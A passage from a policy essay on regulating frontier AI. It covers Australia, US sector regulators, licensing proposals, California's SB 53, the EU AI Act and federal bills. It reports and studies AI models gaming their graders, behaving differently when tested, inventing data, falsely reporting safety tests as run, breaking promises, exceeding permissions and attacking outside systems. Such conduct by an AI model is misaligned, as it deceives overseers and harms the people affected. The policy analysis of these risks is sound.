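Until then, Australia's approach had been close to Google's. In April 2026 the Australian Government said in its response to the *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Australia also had something like a hub, an AI Safety Institute that would work directly with industry regulators, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. The safety priorities ministers announced in July mostly concerned how people and organizations use AI. They included workplace safety, consumer risks and automated decisions by government (Fraser, 2026, *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*).

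Many laws applied to health care. A government review, the TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), points to rules on privacy, consumer protection, medical products and health practitioners. But OpenAI's agent was not a medical product, and OpenAI was not treating patients. The government was the victim of the breach and had to rely on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. According to the Associated Press, it is not clear that the breach broke any Australian law.

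On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for frontier developers, with power to impose penalties. Developers would have six duties, which Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists. They would have to:

- keep models secure throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent experts evaluate their models
- report significant incidents quickly
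- publish their safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards change

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The government has not published the full review behind these plans, so its reasons must partly be inferred. But several of the duties match what went wrong in June. The duty to maintain security during development would cover a prototype in training, and the duty to report quickly is meant to prevent another 84-day wait. Developers would have to report "misaligned behavior" as well as successful break-ins. A health regulator could not easily impose such duties on a company outside its sector, and a duty that covered only health would not cover an agent that broke into a bank.

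Australia is keeping sector regulation. Mills explains that businesses that only use AI would stay mainly under existing consumer, privacy and workplace safety law. The government has not published a bill, set the penalties or settled exactly which companies the new rules would cover. It expects to legislate in early 2027, although EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that it has set no date for introducing the bill.

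Even then, the new regulator would depend on developers wanting to do business in Australia. Inspecting a laboratory in California would be much harder for it than for an American regulator with the same powers.

### One model through five stages

A hypothetical example shows who would hold power and information in the United States. A developer trains a model to do long office tasks. An automated grader gives complete reports higher scores but cannot check every figure. The model learns to invent missing figures and hide that it did. Its scores rise, and the developer mistakes this for progress.

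Before release, the developer tests the model for honesty. The test files are unusually tidy, and the model detects that it is being tested and reports every gap in the data. CAISI also tests the model, with the developer's consent, and finds nothing wrong.

The developer then uses the model in its own laboratory to help check the next one. The model reports that some safety tests succeeded when it never ran them. Months later, banks, hospitals and power companies buy the same model. One bank uses it on mortgage applications. It makes up incomes for applicants with incomplete papers, and the bank wrongly refuses some of them.

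The table applies only the hub-and-spoke approach to a closed model that runs on the developer's computers. It leaves out state laws and federal bills on frontier developers, some of which cover internal use.

| Stage | Who has jurisdiction | Who has the information | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No sector regulator | The developer | The developer |
| Testing before release | No sector regulator, unless the model is part of a product that needs approval | The developer, and CAISI if the developer gives it access | The developer |
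| Use inside the developer | No sector regulator; courts if the model harms someone outside | The developer, and perhaps a victim who notices | The developer |
| Release to businesses | Sector regulators over the buyers; the FTC over the developer's claims | The developer knows the model; each buyer knows its own use | The developer everywhere; a buyer or its regulator in one business or sector |
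| Harm in a sector | The sector regulator over the bank; courts over the bank and the developer | The bank and its applicants see the effects; the developer may be able to find the cause | The bank or its regulator in lending; the developer everywhere |

The banking regulator could make the bank stop using the model and compensate the applicants. This would not affect the hospitals and power companies that bought the same model, or the next model, which the developer may already have released based on safety tests that were never run.

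A careful developer may catch the problem during training, but if the developer isn't careful, nobody else in the first three rows has the power to make up for that.

### What tests of a finished product can miss

The invented model behaves well in tests because it does what it expects the tests to reward. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, found a similar tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

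OpenAI trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because the model behaves the same way in both whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

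The researchers separated them by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They used a language model to write thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained the copies on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated a gap:

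*Gap = share of answers with single quotes when the grader wants them and the leaders don't − share when the leaders want them and the grader doesn't*

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly reported the gap in log-odds because percentages can hide large changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only about 1.4.

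To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

The researchers then tested four versions of o3 from different points in its training, none of which had received safety training. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders, or over an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less across versions when the conflict did not involve the grader.

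In another experiment, with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

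The study is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, and that a model's honesty in a test may depend on what it expects the test to reward. It does not show that the version of o3 that OpenAI sold broke its promises that often. The tests mainly concerned programming, and the evidence of an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

A banking regulator that tested the late version under the second set of beliefs would see it keep its promise 91% of the time, but that result would not show how the model would behave if it expected a reward for finishing the job. Højmark and colleagues learned this by retraining copies of the model, and they saw the trend only because OpenAI gave them earlier versions. A bank that rents access to a closed model usually cannot retrain it or get earlier versions.

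The regulator could still use the study by expecting banks to ask their suppliers for results from similar tests and to treat good behavior in an ordinary test as weak evidence. Open-weight models are easier to examine, and the researchers also used their method on two of them, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5.

### When the developer decides

OpenAI's own tests did find a problem a few months later. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to handle tasks without human help much better than its predecessor (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standards for staying within a task, acting only with permission, and accurately reporting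 what it had done (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*).

A product regulator would have had no right to these test results, because GPT-6.1 Astra never became a product. The regulator could still have learned from the announcement what to look for in other agents. A hospital regulator might ask whether an agent that books operations changes records without permission, and whether it admits doing so. But the regulator would need the test results to judge how often such failures happen, or whether OpenAI's standard was strict enough.

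OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 supports leaving developers some discretion. The company found the fault before customers had the model and gave up a release the day before its annual event for software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. Developers profit from having the best model on the market, and a competitor with the same test results might release its model anyway. OpenAI also plans to build later models on the same base model, so outsiders have to trust it to correct the fault.

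The Frontier Safety Framework, a company policy that Google DeepMind first published in May 2024, sets capability levels at which a model needs extra precautions. Its third version, from September 2025, addresses misalignment partly through assessments of how well a model could undermine human control if it tried.

Google DeepMind's framework describes two levels of risk. At the first, an AI model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out serious interference without further precautions. The framework proposes automatic monitoring, for example of the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. At the second, more dangerous level, such monitoring is no longer enough. The framework has no ready remedy for this case and leaves it to further research, which accurately reflects the state of the field.

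The framework also requires a safety review before the company publicly releases a model that reaches certain levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the third version extends this review to large-scale internal use. The policy therefore covers the stage at which the hypothetical model faked its safety tests, a stage that no sector regulator covers.

But Google DeepMind sets the levels, runs the tests and decides whether the precautions are good enough. It can also change the policy. If a model poses a serious, unaddressed risk to the public, the framework's only provision is that the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities. Google's 2023 design has no alignment rule, so it relies on such policies at these stages.

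### How the hub-and-spoke model could respond

The hub could look for misalignment before release. CAISI can test models for deceptive behavior, and its British counterpart, AISI, has shown that government testers can find some of it. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unapproved attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson reports that in some cases it created fake identities to deceive software developers.

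The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. AISI's Robert Kirk still found the results worrying, because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. Such awareness can also make a model look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with users because they thought they were being tested. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also proposed tests for deception. These would be more reliable if testers could examine versions of a model from training. But CAISI would need the developer's consent to do so, and it could not block a release.

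A stronger reply is that sector regulators can limit what an AI system may do even if they do not know whether it is misaligned. A banking regulator could require a loan officer to approve every refusal. An energy regulator could forbid an agent to disconnect part of the power grid without an operator's consent. These limits work whether the system is misaligned, makes a mistake or follows a hacker's instructions. The sector regulator is also the right body to set them, because it knows which errors people can reverse, such as a refused loan, and which they cannot, such as mistaken surgery.

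Human oversight takes time. A loan officer who reviews 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to notice a missing document, but probably not to discover that the model invented an income and wrote a convincing explanation. Limits on autonomy are harder to evade, but they make agents less useful, so businesses will press regulators to relax them. Neither measure applies to a developer that uses an agent in its own laboratory.

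If a model causes damage, the victim may be able to sue the company that trained it, even if the model was not yet a product. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful during training, so liability law can influence training decisions years before a court examines them.

Liability works best when the damage is visible, the cause is clear and the developer can afford to pay. Applicants unfairly refused a mortgage because of the hypothetical model might never learn why. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it.

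Criminal law poses another difficulty because it often requires proof that a person knew or intended something. The Australian review suggested a new offense for this reason. According to Information Age, a company could be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has accepted the recommendation to consider such a law but has not published one.

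The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the best American example of an existing agency reaching AI developers. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

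Unlike CAISI, the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands, so it may obtain records of a model's training and internal use. If a company told customers that a model was safe while its own tests suggested otherwise, the FTC could treat that as deception.

But the FTC is a general consumer agency, so the inquiry supports Google's reliance on existing law more than its case for sector expertise. The commission also has to connect its findings to consumers, and an agent that enters a foreign government's website during training may not have misled or injured any consumers. The FTC also cannot require a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model.

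The FTC could have more influence over future models through a settlement. In privacy cases, it has often required companies to run a privacy program and accept outside assessments for 20 years. A similar order could require an AI developer to test its models regularly for misalignment, including those it uses only internally. The FTC would first need a case strong enough to win or settle, and the order would bind only that developer.

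## The alternative: a single agency and rules for developers

The design that Google argued against in 2023 would require every developer of highly capable models to get a license from a public authority before training or releasing them. An FTC settlement, by contrast, would bind a single developer after something had gone wrong.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known proposal to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, three days before Google published its white paper. He called for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Developers would have to meet safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the models.

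Altman suggested two ways to decide who needs a license. The easier one was to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which the agency could raise or lower over time. The more accurate one was to list the abilities that would bring a model under the rules, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. He did not want the rules to burden small companies or open-source developers working below the frontier.

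The other witnesses were divided over whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted one. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which was close to Google's position.

Nine days later, Microsoft published a more detailed plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). It divided AI into applications, the models underneath them and the data centers that run those models. Existing agencies and courts would apply existing law to the applications. A new agency would license the most capable models, and the data centers that trained or ran them would need licenses too. A developer would tell the agency about a large training run in advance, assess the model's risks, have insiders and outsiders test it before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Microsoft considered training compute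 a workable but imperfect way to identify the most capable models and expected it to become less reliable.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that July, made the fullest scholarly case for the alternative. Two of its 24 authors, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind. Others came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper shows that people inside Google were working on the rival design within weeks of the June comment. It is not evidence that Google DeepMind disagreed with Google's policy staff, because it notes that its authors do not all endorse every claim and do not speak for their employers.

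Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating models before anyone uses them. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find better prompts or connect the model to other software. Developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, because users find ways around its safeguards. Models also spread, because a developer may publish the weights or a thief may steal them. By the time a sector regulator sees a dangerous use, it may be too late to withdraw the model.

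They wanted governments to develop safety standards with outside experts, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards. Before releasing a model, a developer would assess it for dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. An appendix gave 10^26 training operations as an example of a starting threshold, the same number that Executive Order 14110 used three months later.

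The paper was more cautious about licensing than Altman had been. It discussed licenses for releasing models and possibly for training them, but warned that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to their risks. Licensing would be justified, it said, if models came to pose a severe threat to public safety and weaker measures did not work. That condition is now much closer to being met. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during training and testing.

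### The arguments over licensing

Google's main objection was that upstream rules cannot fit all the ways people use AI. This is a good argument against an agency setting one error rate for cancer screening, pedestrian detection and recipe suggestions.

Google's complaint is a much weaker argument against rules on dangerous capabilities. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can do so whether its developer sells it to hospitals or to law firms, and a regulator can test for that without knowing anything about law firms. The same is true of a model that hides failed safety tests from its developer. Altman, Microsoft, and Anderljung and colleagues all aimed their strictest rules at capabilities of this kind, so Google's complaint mostly did not apply to those rules.

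Project Glasswing's partners wanted Mythos for the same skill that would make it dangerous in a hacker's hands. A license that banned all models with advanced hacking skills would have kept Mythos from the people repairing operating systems. The agency would need to approve a model for some customers and not for others, and to do that well it would have to consult people who know banks, hospitals and power grids.

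The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that licensing treats innovation as guilty until proven innocent. Normally a company may sell a new product unless the government can show that it breaks the law, but under licensing the company must first convince the government to allow it. People who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely know what they missed, so an agency hears more about the harms it allows than about the benefits it delays.

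Congress has nevertheless accepted such a rule for new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, because paying compensation after a disaster is a poor substitute for avoiding it. Whether frontier models belong in this group depends partly on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a review delays a model worth $100 billion a year to its users by 30 days, at a cost of about $8 billion. If the review might prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it must lower the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even a perfect review would fail this test if the original risk were one in a thousand, but if it were one in ten, the result would depend on how much of the danger reviewers could find.

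Licensing could also favor large companies. OpenAI and Microsoft were among the market leaders when they proposed it, and a rule that costs every developer $10 million a year hurts a company with $50 million in revenue far more than one with $50 billion. Defenders of licensing reply that a high threshold exempts nearly all small companies. A startup that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model would not need a license.

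That reply works for most of the industry, but not for a new company about to catch up with the leaders, which is the competitor they have most reason to fear. It also does little for developers of open-weight models, who could not monitor every user if a license required it. But licensing may still be a good way to prevent biological attacks even if OpenAI profits from it, and Google, also an incumbent, opposed a new agency.

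The hardest objection to answer is that regulators may not know enough to regulate AI well. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It finds that they often do not match the harms they are meant to prevent, and that goals such as safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness can conflict. Licensing and auditing also depend on technical standards that do not exist. An agency cannot sensibly decide whether a model is safe enough to release if experts disagree about how to measure safety, and its approval might reassure the public without good reason.

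Two years later, this is still a serious problem. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model's honesty in a test can depend on what it expects the grader to reward. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that a requirement for CAISI to test models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test them. With its present budget, CAISI could end up either delaying releases or approving models without proper scrutiny.

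However, the shortage of knowledge is partly a result of having no rules, because a government that sees only what developers choose to show it will learn slowly. Guha and colleagues themselves supported some measures that would teach the government more, such as reporting of harmful incidents. Regulating frontier developers is also a smaller job than regulating all of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

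The objection therefore supports starting with incident reports and access to models, which an agency can require before it knows enough to grant or refuse licenses. California took roughly this approach.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Of those, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

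These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began as a company policy that Google could quietly abandon. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, and the state can punish it for violating its published framework. But the developer still decides what the framework requires, so a company with a lax framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

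The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. These conditions cover both misuse and misalignment.

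SB 53 also covers models that have not been released. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the previous section's example, the model faked its safety tests at this stage, when no sector regulator had jurisdiction. But the state receives only the developer's own account, and a developer deceived by its model will unknowingly understate the risk.

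Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas most other kinds of incident must involve a death or injury. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so the company would probably have had to report it to California only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

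The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties and a much smaller share for the leading developers. California cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more than the penalty because employees know things that no summary includes.

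New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York's act is stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

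These state laws are binding, but they may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states kept passing them anyway. Congress could override them more decisively. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a draft federal bill from June might have displaced three state laws on frontier developers.

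### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of all general-purpose models sold there, and stricter ones for developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. A code of practice that most leading developers have signed lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

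The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, but it does not approve models in advance.

The EU AI Act is weak on internal use and incident reporting. Its duties cover a model's development if the developer later sells the model in the EU, but a model that a company keeps for its own work is largely outside the act. The act's definition of a serious incident also fits AI models poorly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* applies the definition to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical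 objects, so the statute alone would probably not have required a report. The Commission has recognized this problem and tried to address it in guidelines.

### Federal orders and promises

The federal government has asked developers for much of what California and Europe require. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, as Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's models, so developers could not safely assume that federal oversight would remain voluntary.

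On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon makes the best American open-weight model. The signatories made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

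Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had begun work and told the laboratories to report incidents of AI systems going rogue.

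The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines in early December. By 31 December, each of the six companies is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor under contract, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

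A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. That arrangement failed at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large fees. Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors don't yet have agreed rules to apply or a public board that inspects their work.

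None of these federal measures binds a developer. They may still work for a while, because the companies want government contracts and good relations with the White House, and because Commerce has shown that it can treat them much more harshly. The FTC might also treat it as deceptive if a company falsely claimed in public to have had an independent audit. But a signatory that withdrew from the accord would break no law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans should not have to trust institutions about the safety of frontier AI systems without evidence they can verify.

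### Three federal bills

Congress has moved much closer to regulating AI developers since the summer of 2025, when senators debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and rejected it 99 to 1 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). By September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, though it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

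*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three detailed proposals that were competing by early December. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who evaluates the models and whether the developer must wait for permission.

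Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It sorted developers into tiers by size and would have replaced differing state rules with a uniform national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Its definition of catastrophic risk uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and large ones would also report catastrophic risks from internal use (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An under secretary of commerce would license private organizations to verify the largest developers' work.

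The July version of the bill was much stricter about late reports than California's law. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and they would have had to report three of the four kinds even if no harm occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the bill had covered that breach and the 72 hours had started immediately, the report would have been 81 days late and the penalty could have reached $81 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The bill also required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to check every year whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies.

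Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the **MONITOR** bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the closest to Altman's 2023 proposal because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would evaluate the models. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies, so that no company could opt out. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, its main contribution would be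 replacing private pressure with a procedure that developers can read in advance and challenge in court.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of **SAFE AI** on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only bipartisan proposal of the three. It would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

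Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended, such as breaking into a website.

SAFE AI would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the computing power and other resources that go into them, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. No sector regulator has comparable powers, because none of them oversees AI research.

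Only SAFE AI would involve an outsider with legal authority before a developer uses a new model to check the next one. Approval under MONITOR comes at release, when the model may already have been in use internally for months. FRONTIER, at least in its July version, relies on the developer to report what happens inside the company.

The bill's most obvious weakness is delay. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Anthropic would not announce Mythos for another ten months. If the bill became law in early 2027, most of it would start to apply in the second half of 2028 and would cover models that nobody can describe yet.

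SAFE AI would also give CAISI inspectors who can recommend blocking a model. Developers may show CAISI their worst results today partly because it cannot punish them. The inspectors would depend less on goodwill, but companies would probably be more guarded with them. Inspectors inside the laboratory might still see problems that a company would not volunteer, if CAISI can hire enough people with the expertise to recognize them.

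| Law or bill | What it covers | Risks named | Use inside the developer | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California; in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, loss of control; more than 50 people or $1 billion | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | No |
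| RAISE Act, New York; from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No |
| AI Act, EU; in force for general-purpose models | General-purpose models sold in the EU; stricter duties, as a rule, above 10^25 operations | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation (in the code of practice) | Mostly only if the developer also sells the model in the EU | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
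| FRONTIER Act; bill | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Catastrophic risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion (July version) | Large developers report catastrophic risks (July version) | Yes (revised version) |
| MONITOR Act; bill | Advanced AI models | Dangers of the most advanced AI | Approval applies to release | Yes; no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act; draft | Frontier models | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security; self-improving AI | Government tests before internal use | Yes |

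None of the three bills is close to becoming law. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its session ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but the president, who has so far preferred voluntary agreements, could veto any bill they pass.

The high damage thresholds may also exclude important smaller incidents. Anthropic's proposed bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Such limits keep an agency out of small matters, but the Medicare breach fell below them, and governments have learned more about runaway agents from it than from any catastrophe.

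### Replacing sector regulators or joining them

In 2023, Google presented the choice as sector regulators or a "Department of AI", but most of its opponents had not proposed such a department. Microsoft wanted existing agencies to keep responsibility for applications, and Anderljung and colleagues confined their rules to frontier models. The laws and bills in the table take the same approach. SB 53 does not change what the FDA may ask about a tumor detector, and a bank would still have to explain why it refused a mortgage even if the language model it used had a federal license.

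Sector regulators and a regulator of developers would often need each other. When ten products built on the same model drop the word "not" from their summaries, the health regulator is well placed to notice that patients are getting the wrong drugs, and the regulator of developers could make the developer fix the model for everyone. This works only if the regulators share reports. California's incident reports go to its emergency office, and the federal bills would send theirs to the Commerce Department, so someone would still have to pass the relevant ones on to the FDA or a banking regulator.

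Europe already has rules for both uses of AI and developers. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities are to enforce separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, while the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The EU has postponed many of the rules on high-risk uses, so there is little experience yet of how well the two kinds of rules work together.

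A license could displace other protections even if it left the sector regulators alone. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. The Court based its ruling on a clause in the medical device law, and Congress could write a similar clause into an AI licensing act. The developer of a licensed model could then use the government's approval to block lawsuits by people the model harmed. SAFE AI instead makes developers liable for what their models do to outsiders.

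## Google's 2026 proposal for a separate frontier body

In June 2026 Google moved partway towards its opponents' position. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* accepts that developers of frontier models need a dedicated overseer, but proposes a private body instead of a new agency. Google calls this body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The industry would pay for it, and a federal department such as Commerce, the Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Google still prefers existing law for everyday uses of AI.

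### Everyday applications

Google argues that whatever is illegal without AI is also illegal with it, and that rules should regulate what a system produces, not the science behind it. It made much the same argument in 2023.

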